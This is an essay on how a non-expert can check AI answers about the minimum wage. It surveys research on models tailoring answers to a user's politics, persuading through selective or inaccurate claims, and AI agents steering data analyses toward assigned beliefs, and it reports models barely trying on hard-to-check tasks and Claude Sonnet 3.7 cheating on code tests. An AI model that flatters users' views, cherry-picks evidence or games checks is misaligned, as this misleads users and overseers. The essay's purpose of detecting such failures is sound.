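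The study used 450 policy dilemmas, some of them about the minimum wage. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, hourly earnings for low-wage workers increase by 20 percent, and 12 percent of small businesses report moving operations to neighbouring areas. Thirteen models commented on the dilemmas, sometimes after reading a user's opinion and sometimes after reading a profile of the user's political group. A panel of AI judges then scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

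For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between answers to right-leaning and left-leaning users was 10.3 points when users gave an opinion and 4.6 points when they gave only an identity. For Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15.8 points when users gave only an identity, but when they gave an opinion, its answers moved away from that opinion by 5.2 points. A test that used only opinions would have suggested, if anything, that Kimi tends to disagree with users.

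The judges also recorded whether a comment left out one side's facts. This happened in 9 percent of comments when the model had no information about the user, 20 percent when it had the user's identity, and 28 percent when it had the user's opinion. So identity can shift an answer while leaving fewer visible signs than opinion does, and comparing answers given to different users is a better way to catch the shift than reading one answer alone.

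The prompt asked for an opinion and told the model it was writing for a user with a given background, which nearly invites it to tailor its answer. In a small check, the judges' scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. I expect smaller shifts when the prompt simply asks for a number.

Weaker hints may have less effect. Hagar added notes saying the user was a college professor or a real estate broker, occupations that lean Democratic and Republican respectively in the United States, and found no significant effect on the political leaning of the sources cited. But a real question contains many hints, and its author may not notice them. The owner could ask a friend with no view on the law to write the question, then add only the sentence about the asker.

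### The asker with no stated view

The answer a model gives without any information about the asker may not be its honest opinion. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) compared six models' answers to survey questions with those of real Democrats and Republicans. With no information about the asker, the models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the most partisan questions. The range was 85 to 93 percent when the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, and 14 to 43 percent when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican.

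Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models picked the Democratic answer 75 percent of the time. When asked to describe this person, they nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic, and they often gave the multiple-choice format as their reason. A model's account of its own reasons may be wrong, but these guesses fit the pattern in the models' answers.

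In the minimum-wage test, the model may therefore have written the middle row for an imagined professor. The test needs both opposing versions because an owner who compared the middle row only with the supporter's row might see little change and conclude that the model doesn't tailor its answers.

How readily a model accepts an argument may also depend on who makes it. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, found that models accepted arguments from left-leaning users more readily than from right-leaning ones, even when both defended the same position. For example, two users might both oppose a tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it expands the state. Since the users made different arguments, the difference in acceptance may have come from the arguments rather than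 from who made them.

### Contradictions between different questions

Asking one question as two people is the simplest case of a wider method. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, look for sets of questions whose true answers must be consistent with each other. If a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the 2026 World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50 percent chance of surviving the group stage. If it gives less, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, and you can know this before the tournament starts.

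A check uses questions whose true answers must be related in a known way. If the model's answers aren't related in that way, at least one of them is wrong. In the changed-asker test, the questions differ only in who is asking, so the factual answers must be the same.

Fluri and colleagues tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If there are no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning. Leela rates positions from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). Across 200,000 such positions, its rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Those large errors are rare, but even a beginner can recognise them.

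The owner can check the model's minimum-wage estimates in a similar way. The probability that the law eliminated more than 3 percent of fast-food jobs cannot be higher than the probability that it eliminated more than 1 percent. Dube's wage increase and elasticity of −0.04 together imply a job loss of about 0.3 percent. If the model gives both figures as correct in one session but reports a 3 percent loss for the same workers and period in another, its answers contradict each other.

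The rule has to be one that both sides accept. "A larger rise must eliminate more jobs" is a contested economic claim, though it sounds like logic. Some economists think a modest rise can increase employment where employers have the power to hold wages down, so a model that breaks this rule may be right.

### The same error for everyone

Developers can train models to pass such tests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes a method in which a "teacher" gets a plain multiple-choice question and a "student" gets the same question plus a user's remark favouring a wrong answer. Training makes the student's response more like the teacher's. This should reduce tailoring of answers to the user, but if the teacher is wrong, the student learns to give the wrong answer whoever asks.

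Shared errors seem to be common in economics. In *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked 20 models to predict whether one thing had raised or lowered another, and checked their answers against results published in leading economics and finance journals. In 1,056 of the cases, supporters of government intervention and supporters of free markets would expect different results, as they do for the minimum wage. Closed models were right on 60.8 percent of these cases and 74.5 percent of the others.

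Seventeen of the 20 models did better when the published result favoured the interventionist side. Average accuracy was 70.3 percent on those results and 59.8 percent on results that favoured the market side. Lee and colleagues interpret this as ideological bias. But there were 507 interventionist results and only 371 market ones, so the models averaged about 150 errors on each side. A model could show a similar gap without any ideology if it had learned which kind of result was more common.

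In *Silicon Experts*, Gürdal and Torul (2026) found a lean in the other direction. They compared 15 models with the economists polled by the Kent A. Clark Center, and 13 of the models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. The two studies use different standards, published results in one and expert opinion in the other, so both could be right. Neither study varied who was asking, and the errors they describe could appear in answers to both the owner and the organiser.

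Gürdal and Torul also found that the models matched the experts less often on questions that divided the experts, and the minimum wage is one such question. A model's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it would match them. Grok 4.1 rated its confidence at 8.4 out of 10 on average, but chose the experts' most common answer only 45 percent of the time. A model like that could confidently give the owner and the organiser the same wrong number.

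## Second check: the facts and the argument in the answer

If a model gives everyone the same wrong number, changing the asker will not expose it. The restaurant owner can still examine the answer itself. Suppose the model wrote this:

"California raised its fast-food minimum wage from $16 to $20 an hour. Using government employment data, Clemens, Edwards and colleagues estimate that this reduced fast-food employment by about 3.5 percent after two years. The law shows that employers respond to large rises by cutting jobs. A similar rise in our state would therefore eliminate about 3.5 percent of fast-food jobs."

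This invented answer contains a quoted figure, a description of a study, an inference and a prediction. The times below are guesses at how long a careful person with no training in economics would need.

| Part of the answer | What the owner can verify | Rough cost | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure of 3.5 percent | That the study reports it for this law and period | 5 minutes | Whether the estimate is right |
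| The description of the study | That the economists used these data, and which limits they admit | 1 hour | Whether the method is sound |
| The inference about employers in general | Whether it follows if the study is right | 10 minutes | Whether California is typical |
| The prediction for another state | Whether it matches the earlier figures | 1 minute | Whether it will come true |

The easy checks are worth doing because models do invent statistics. But a mismatch doesn't always mean the model invented the figure. The estimate in the Clemens study changed between versions, so the model's figure may come from a different version. The answer also generalizes from one industry in one state to employers everywhere, a weakness readers can spot without knowing economics.

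The prediction is the part the owner cares about, and it will remain the hardest to check even if the state passes the law.

### True facts and a wrong conclusion

An answer can pass all the easy checks and still be wrong. For example, ten equally good published studies of a wage law might estimate changes in employment of −3, −2.5, −2, −1.5, −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 percent, for an average of −1 percent. A model that cites only the three lowest can accurately report an average of −2.5 percent, and a model that cites only the three highest can accurately report an average gain of 0.5 percent. In either case, the owner could look up the three cited studies and find every figure correct.

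Leaving out a single fact can have a similar effect. California's law raised the legal minimum wage for fast-food workers by 25 percent, but it raised their actual wages by only about 7 percent. Dube's lower estimate implies that the law eliminated about 0.3 percent of fast-food jobs. Someone who doesn't know the 7 percent figure will probably expect a law that raises actual wages by 25 percent elsewhere to eliminate about 0.3 percent of jobs too. If Dube's elasticity of −0.04 also holds for larger rises, that law would eliminate 1 percent of jobs, over three times as many.

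A model can also include all the relevant evidence but weigh it wrongly. Dube's two estimates imply losses of 0.3 and 1.3 percent. Putting 90 percent of the weight on the first gives a loss of 0.4 percent, and putting 90 percent on the second gives 1.2 percent. Either answer would cite the same two estimates, and the owner can't look up the correct weights.

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, used a game to study persuasion by selective truth. A persuader who knows everything about three policy proposals talks to a listener who knows only some of it. The listener starts out preferring one proposal and would switch to a second after learning all the facts. But if the listener learns two particular facts and not the others, the third proposal, which the persuader wants, will look best. In the first experiment, the listener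 was a program that always picked the best proposal according to the facts it had, but a selective choice of facts could still mislead it.

OpenAI's o3 model excelled at this game when the researchers showed it the program's information and preferences, but did no better than chance when it had to find these out by asking. Someone who writes an opinion into a question gives a model some of that information without being asked. o3 was better than people at persuading human listeners, and its advantage was clearest when it could see what the listeners knew. Moore and colleagues suspect that rhetoric helped, since people respond to it, unlike the program.

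### Why answers full of facts persuade

In the largest of these experiments, people found answers with many factual claims the most convincing. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

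Each model followed one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to moral values or supplying facts and evidence. Facts worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim went with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Personal information about the listener added less than half a point. (That result concerns arguments for a fixed position, so it doesn't tell us how well a model can please readers by changing its position to suit them.)

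The researchers then had a model with web search rate 466,769 of the claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers'. It rated 81 percent of the claims accurate, but accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. When told to supply facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, while the accurate share dropped from 78 to 62 percent. That works out at nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, up from about two.

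The false claims seem to be a by-product of making many claims, rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told a Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, persuasion also did not rise with the number of inaccurate claims once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

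A later study with some of the same researchers, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI models with 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more.

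The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The models then did no better than the debaters, who by then had practised against the AI that beat them.

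Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that doesn't help an owner who decides about next year's staffing on the evening of the conversation.

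At five minutes per claim, checking 37 claims would take about three hours, whereas the typical conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes. The owner could check a sample instead, but should choose it at random because a model may attach its best sources to its safest claims. If 62 percent of claims are accurate, a random sample of five will include at least one inaccurate claim 91 percent of the time. At 81 percent accuracy, it will do so 65 percent of the time.

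It would also be sensible to ask for a short answer containing only the claims the conclusion depends on. Short messages were less persuasive in the experiment, and they leave less to check. The researchers didn't test whether short messages leave readers with more accurate beliefs.

### Whether the truth is easier to argue for

Readers could safely check less if true claims were naturally more convincing. Researchers can measure this "truth advantage", which is how much more often a persuader succeeds when arguing for a true claim than for a false one.

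In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave participants a ten-question quiz that included trivia and forecasts. Each question had two possible answers, and participants earned money for choosing correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human persuader who earned money for success. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Participants knew that the advice might be unhelpful, and they were not allowed to search the web.

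When Claude argued for an answer, participants chose it 88.6 percent of the time if it was true and 45.7 percent if it was false. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. People working alone were right 70.2 percent of the time, so a persuader arguing for the truth was often recommending an answer the person would have given anyway, which accounts for some of the gap between true and false answers.

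Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong one, compared with their accuracy when working alone. Someone who got both kinds of advice equally often would do slightly worse than with no advice. In a follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions, the gain was 8.3 points and the loss was 17.5.

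Claude's true arguments were still more effective than its false ones after allowing for how often people were right on their own. The true arguments corrected about 41 percent of the errors people made alone (12.2 of 29.8 percentage points), while the false arguments overturned about 22 percent of their correct answers (15.1 of 70.2 points). What people already knew probably explains much of this difference. The owner and the organiser start with opposite beliefs about the minimum wage, so at least one of them will have to resist a false argument without such knowledge.

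Participants also complied with Claude less often after noticing that it had argued for a wrong answer. Compliance was 60.5 percent among those who had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. This defence works only on questions where the reader knows enough to notice the error.

True arguments about conspiracy theories were not consistently more persuasive than false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 percent of the theories false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the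 theory and lowered it by 12.1 points when it argued against. The difference in size between the two effects was not statistically significant.

Participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger than the arguments against them. But the arguments against produced more very large changes, moving 16 percent of people by 40 points or more, compared with 7 percent for the arguments in favour.

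When the researchers told the standard GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its arguments against the theories still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them raised it by only 4.6. In about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, the model did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. When it did promote the theory, it had 64 percent of the effect it had when it was free to lie, apparently because it emphasised suggestive facts and left out context.

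Costello and colleagues call the accuracy of each claim local truth and the accuracy of the conclusion global truth. A spot check tests only local truth. When the model was instructed to be accurate, 5.9 percent of its claims for the theories were clearly false, and 4.0 percent of its claims against them. At those rates, a random sample of five claims would include at least one clearly false claim about 26 percent of the time when the model was promoting a theory and 18 percent of the time when it was rebutting one. Finding five accurate claims should therefore barely change the owner's opinion of the conclusion.

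Developers may be able to give true claims an advantage that readers don't give them. In the last experiment, the researchers allowed four models from different companies to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 promoted the conspiracy theories in 88 to 97 percent of cases. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5 percent of the conversations in which it was supposed to promote it, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. But models wouldn't resist every false conclusion, because a one-sided summary of labour economics is less obviously objectionable than a conspiracy theory about the moon landings.

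### Explanations, corrections and warnings

Readers who cannot check everything can ask a model to help. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared models' explanations with search results as aids to fact-checking, in experiments with 80 crowdworkers. People relied too heavily on explanations that were wrong. Si and colleagues concluded that an explanation may not reliably replace reading the retrieved passages, especially when a mistake would have serious consequences. Models have improved greatly since 2023 and now make fewer mistakes, but the quiz and conspiracy experiments give no reason to think that people have become better at noticing the ones that remain.

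Correcting false claims can undo much of the damage from a misleading conversation. After the conversations promoting conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them and used a second conversation to rebut the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. These participants had an advantage that the owner lacks, because the researchers knew which conversations had been misleading and told them.

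A general warning is easier to give, but it can do harm by making people less willing to give up a mistaken belief. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief they held that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers told ChatGPT to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, but by only 0.86 points among people who had first read a strong warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The people who read this warning also wrote more and argued back more, though ChatGPT's instructions were the same.

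### The dispute over whether checking is easier than answering

AI safety researchers disagree about how much people can achieve by checking work they could not have done themselves. Leike, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. If so, people could hand much of the research on making AI safe to AI systems and concentrate on judging the results. Leike pointed out that football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play at that level, and that comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Many problems in computer science have the same property. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a sudoku, which takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check.

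Leike's example of academic research is closest to the minimum-wage case. Writing a paper for NeurIPS, a major AI conference, takes over 1,000 hours, while four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet separate committees agree on whether to accept a paper 77 percent of the time. Much of that agreement could be chance, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Two committees could also agree about a paper and both be wrong about whether its result is true.

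Leike also listed exceptions. Nutritional supplements are often of poor quality because buyers would need laboratory equipment to test them. Work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than ordinary work. The same may be true of work the evaluator cannot try out, such as code that is too risky to run. An answer about the minimum wage has all three problems to some degree. The owner lacks the economist's tools, approval training may have taught the model to be convincing, and nobody can rerun California's economy without the law.

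Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks such failures are normal. Wentworth expects that research into almost any everyday object, such as a keyboard, a carpet or a refrigerator, would uncover defects that make life worse and would have been worth paying to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these defects because buyers don't know what to look for. Wentworth expects that safety research delegated to AI would go wrong in the same way, with important flaws where nobody thought to look.

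The discussion below the essay includes a case much like the owner's. Someone reads a paper claiming that a certain protein affects inflammation after skull surgery. The reader can look for signs of careless statistics or made-up data, but can't tell from the paper alone whether the result is right.

Wentworth supports the general claim mostly with personal experience, and one commenter reported that learning more about popular products had instead mostly revealed good features they hadn't noticed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* offers some support for the claim in AI systems. It describes current models as barely trying on tasks that are very hard to check, such as conceptual writing. This is also one user's impression, but we would expect approval training to produce this pattern. Automatic checks can fail too. In *Alignment is not solved*, a 2026 essay that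 is still broadly optimistic, Leike notes that Claude Sonnet 3.7 tended to cheat on the tests meant to check its code.

Leike and Wentworth disagree partly because they use different standards. Leike compares the effort of checking work with the effort of producing it, while Wentworth asks whether the checking people actually do is good enough. Reviewing a survey of minimum-wage research might take a tenth of the work of writing it and still be far more than the owner can manage.

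Leike is right about questions that the owner can settle by looking at one thing, such as whether a study contains a figure, whether a sum is correct, or whether two statements contradict each other. Leike is also right about flaws that someone else has already found. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike observes that judging whether a bug is real after a second model has pointed it out is much easier than finding it. Similarly, an owner who is shown Dube's study will see immediately that the model left out contrary evidence.

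Wentworth is right about questions where the owner must be confident that nothing is wrong or missing. The owner would have to know the research literature to confirm that the model omitted no important study, and would have to judge the studies' methods to confirm that it weighed them properly. An honest economist needs the same knowledge to write the answer, so checking it instead of writing it saves much less work than checking a sudoku instead of solving it. A misleading answer can take less work to write than to check, because its author needs only one suitable study and a few good paragraphs.

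## Third check: the data analysis behind the answer

A model can also analyse data itself instead of citing other people's studies. Suppose it downloads the government's employment figures, writes code and tells the restaurant owner that California's $20 minimum wage eliminated 3 percent of fast-food jobs. The owner asks for the data and code and pays a statistician to review them. The statistician reruns the code, gets 3 percent again and finds no mistakes.

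The owner now knows that the model didn't invent the number and that its method is respectable. But other respectable methods might give a different number from the same data. An analysis path is a complete set of choices leading from a dataset to a conclusion. The statistician has checked only the path the model reported.

### The choices in a minimum-wage study

A study of a law like California's involves at least four choices that could change the result.

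| Choice | Two defensible options | Why the answer may change |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison regions | All other states, or a weighted mix of places whose earlier history matched California's | The two give different estimates of what would have happened without the law |
| Period | Starting in April 2024, when the law took effect, or in September 2023, when the state passed it | Employers may have cut jobs early |
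| Workers counted | Fast-food workers only, or all restaurant workers | Other restaurants may have hired people who would have worked in fast food |
| Controls (other influences the analysis adjusts for) | Only a few, or many, such as population and total private employment | Adjusting can remove unrelated causes, but also part of the law's own effect |

An analysis with four choices can be done in 16 ways if each choice has two options, and in 81 ways if each has three. A single choice can change the result a good deal, as the choice of comparison regions did for Dube's two estimates.

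*Ideological bias in the production of research findings* (Borjas and Breznau, 2026) reports that published estimates of how minimum wages affect the employment of low-paid workers range from strongly negative to strongly positive. Some of this variation may be real, because the studies cover different laws and places. To find out how much of it comes from the analysts, researchers have to give many analysts the same data.

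### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) had 73 teams of social scientists use the same international surveys to test whether immigration reduces public support for government social programs. Of the teams' 1,253 estimates, a quarter were negative and statistically significant, about 17 percent were positive and significant, and the rest could not be distinguished from zero. Some teams drew more than one conclusion. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of the 89 conclusions, supported it in 23 and called it untestable with these data in 12.

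Breznau and colleagues recorded over a hundred of the teams' decisions and characteristics, but these left 95.2 percent of the variation in the estimates unexplained. The researchers' expertise and prior beliefs had no significant association with their results.

In *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, Engzell (2023) objects that the teams were testing several hypotheses, since they could choose among six social programs and different measures of immigration. Engzell adds that most estimates were close to zero and that much of the variation was within teams. These are good reasons not to lose faith in social science, but the phrase "many jobs" is just as open to interpretation, and the owner sees only one estimate.

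Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the results and found that teams that wanted looser immigration laws tended to report more positive effects of immigration than teams that wanted tougher ones. Five analysis choices accounted for about two thirds of the difference, including whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad (the stock) or as net arrivals per year (the flow).

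This finding is suggestive at best, because only nine of the 71 teams in the reanalysis were anti-immigration. It is also disputed. In *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, Auspurg and Brüderl (2026) say that a coding error effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the ideology hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once they correct the error. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny any coding error and stand by their conclusions.

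In economics, Jelveh, Kogut and Naidu (2022) collected published estimates from a range of policy fields, including the minimum wage, and found that results in several of them correlated with the authors' predicted politics. The correlation doesn't show which came first, because an economist who keeps finding job losses from minimum wage increases may become more conservative as a result.

### Giving an AI agent an opinion

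Experimenters can assign political beliefs to AI agents (models that write and run their own code), which they cannot do with economists. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents one of two opposing beliefs on each of four questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, whether social media harms teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight.

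They ran 20 agents per belief, or 160 in all. The instructions described the belief in a short paragraph and told the agent to analyse the data rigorously, without specifying a result to find. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and could see all its earlier results. It then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results from the same data. Agents opposed to immigration tended to find that it reduced support for welfare, while agents in favour of it tended to find the opposite. Their average estimates differed by 0.020, or 72 percent of the 0.028 gap between human teams on the same question. The human gap means that if immigrants' share of the population rose by one percentage point, the two groups of human teams would differ by 2.8 points in their estimates of the change in welfare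 support.

The 72 percent is less reliable than it looks. For the human figure, Miao and colleagues compared 42 of the earlier study's teams by whether they had expected immigration to reduce support for welfare, which is different from their views on immigration policy. Breznau and colleagues had found no significant link between that expectation and the teams' results. The effect on the agents doesn't depend on this comparison, because the experimenters assigned the agents' beliefs. The effect also appeared when they used a different company's model, and when they told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate.

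The agents' results also looked more certain than the human teams' results. A z-score is an estimate divided by its standard error, and scores above about 2 or below about -2 usually count as statistically significant. The z-scores of the two groups of agents differed by 5.7, while those of the two groups of human teams differed by 0.6. A reader who takes statistical significance as a sign of reliability would find the agents' opposing reports more convincing than the researchers'.

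Miao and colleagues then shuffled the immigration figures among about 107 combinations of country and survey year, so that a country's figures were no longer related to its residents' opinions. The opposing agents still reported different effects, with a gap of 0.008, two fifths of the gap with the real data. Any pattern the agents found in the shuffled data was there by chance, and each side tended to find the patterns it expected.

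The owner's statistician could try something similar by running the model's whole procedure on a state that passed no wage law, as if it had passed one in September 2023. If the procedure finds a 3 percent job loss there too, the owner should doubt the figure for California.

### How a belief changes the result

Miao and colleagues recorded every statistical model the agents fitted, so they could see when the two sides diverged. After the first round, the two sides' results were nearly identical on all four questions. The gap grew over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different analyses, and grew again when each agent chose its main finding.

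In one example of exploration, two agents got almost the same slightly negative estimates from a simple analysis. The anti-immigration agent took them as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result, and decided to adjust for them next. That suspicion was sensible, but each agent was more suspicious of results it didn't expect.

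Over many rounds, this led the agents to favour different measures. Analyses of immigrant stocks mostly gave negative results, while analyses of flows more often gave positive ones. The odds of a pro-immigration agent using flows were 2.2 times those for an anti-immigration agent. In the minimum-wage case, a model that expects job losses might accept the first comparison group that shows them, while a model that expects none might try a weighted group next.

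Selection can have a large effect even if both sides explore the same paths. Suppose the estimates from all defensible paths follow a bell curve centred on a 1 percent job loss, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If a model draws 100 paths at random and reports the largest loss, it will report about 3.5 percent on average. If it reports the result most favourable to the law, it will report a gain of about 1.5 percent. These figures treat the 100 results as independent, but real paths overlap, so the range would usually be narrower. A model can also be selective about which published studies it cites, but when it analyses data itself, it can produce the studies as well. Each run in the experiment took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

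### What the reviewers could see

A different company's model reviewed the 160 opposing reports and judged that 137, or 86 percent, had no major methodological error. Pass rates were similar for both sides. Miao and colleagues excluded the 23 that failed from their results. They also had people with PhD-level statistical training review a random sample of 40 reports, without telling them that AI had produced the reports. Three people reviewed each report, and a majority passed 31 of the 40, or 78 percent.

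The reviewers read a summary of each analysis that listed the data, variables, controls and statistical method, but they didn't see the code. Before the review, another AI agent had fixed problems in how the analyses calculated their uncertainty. The pass rates therefore apply to summaries of corrected analyses, and a statistician with the original code might find more mistakes.

It is also unclear how reliable a pass was. The AI reviewer agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports, or 70 percent. If the AI passed 86 percent of this sample too, it and the human majority would have agreed about 70 percent of the time even if each had passed reports at random at its own rate. Miao and colleagues use a different correction for chance and describe the agreement as moderate. Either way, the experts did not agree closely enough for one statistician's approval to be decisive.

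In the human study, researchers had ranked the quality of other teams' designs from brief descriptions. Borjas and Breznau found that moderate teams scored higher on average than teams at either extreme, so reviewers may notice something odd about a design even when they wouldn't reject it. The owner could ask the statistician to compare the model's analysis with several alternatives, since asking only whether it is acceptable invites a yes. But Borjas and Breznau acknowledge that the scores may partly reflect how conventional a design was.

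### Asking for a particular answer

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* by Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) reports 4,946 runs of AI agents, using four models and three datasets covering red cards in football, the time programmers take with AI assistance, and television news and political views. The agents received one of five sets of instructions. One was neutral, one described the hypothesis as probably false, and one described it as true. The other two told the agent to search for evidence in favour of the hypothesis, in the stronger version by maximising that evidence by whatever means.

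The share of runs that supported the hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking instructions, depending on the dataset. But the share differed only modestly between agents that merely expected the hypothesis to be true and agents that expected it to be false. This seems to conflict with the results of Miao and colleagues, whose agents received no instruction to look for support.

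| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mildest opposing instructions | Strong beliefs about the subject, with a reminder in every round | The hypothesis is probably false, or true |
| Required search | 100 statistical models per agent | No set number |
| Quantity to estimate | Left open in the main experiment | Fixed in advance |
| Material for the AI reviewer | A summary of the final analysis | The full record of the run |
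| Main outcome | Size of the estimated effect | Share of runs supporting the hypothesis |

Fixing the quantity probably doesn't explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues still found similar gaps when they fixed it. The long search is a more likely explanation, because their agents hardly differed after ten statistical models but differed clearly after 100. They also told the agents to "recall your perspective" at the start of each round, so repeated reminders of a belief may also have influenced them. Neither experiment separates the effect of the search from that of the reminders.

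If this explanation is right, an opinion in the owner's question will do little damage when the model runs a few regressions, and more when it searches for hours. Changing the asker's stated identity would help reveal this, as long as the model repeats the whole analysis each time.

Access to the full record helped the AI auditor in the second experiment. It rejected 57 percent of runs with the strongest instructions and 23 percent of runs with neutral ones, often because the agent had searched for a favourable analysis or overstated its findings. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the differences between instructions but did not eliminate them. The owner should therefore ask for a log of everything the model tried, not just the code behind the final number.

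### The m-value

A log may contain hundreds of results, so the owner needs a way to judge where the reported one falls among them. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for multiverse value), which is the probability that an acceptable analysis path, drawn from a stated collection of paths, gives a claim at least as extreme as the reported one.

Suppose the statistician samples 1,000 acceptable paths for the California law, and 20 of them find a job loss of 3 percent or more. If the claim was about job losses from the start, m is 20/1,000, or 0.02. This is the one-sided version. Miao and colleagues normally use a two-sided version for claims that could have gone either way:

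m = 2 × the smaller of (share of paths at or below the reported result, share at or above it)

This gives 0.04 for the same 20 paths. If the model had reported the median result, about half the paths would be on each side of it and m would be close to 1.

The more familiar p-value is the probability that chance variation in the data would give a result at least this extreme, under the chosen analysis, if the law had no effect. The m-value instead measures how the result holds up when the analysis varies and the data stay the same. The 3 percent loss could have a p-value of 0.001 and an m-value of 0.02. It would then be hard to explain by chance within the chosen analysis, but few other analyses would produce it.

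To estimate m, Miao and colleagues use a procedure called Agentic Bootstrap. Agents with opposing beliefs and agents with no stated belief all analyse the same data. The researchers keep every statistical model that passes AI review, including those the agents didn't choose to report. For the immigration question, 60 runs produced about 6,000 models, of which 4,392 were kept. The whole collection cost about $100.

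The middle 95 percent of z-scores ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so the same data could support a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. The middle 95 percent of effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95 percent confidence interval, so a statistician who reported only that interval would have greatly understated the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m for 897 estimates from the human teams. If these had been random draws from the agents' collection, 5 percent would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5 percent did. Among statistically significant estimates, 40 percent of the human ones had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7 percent of the agents'. One human estimate had an m-value of 0.03 and a z-score of −12.2, which normally counts as overwhelming evidence.

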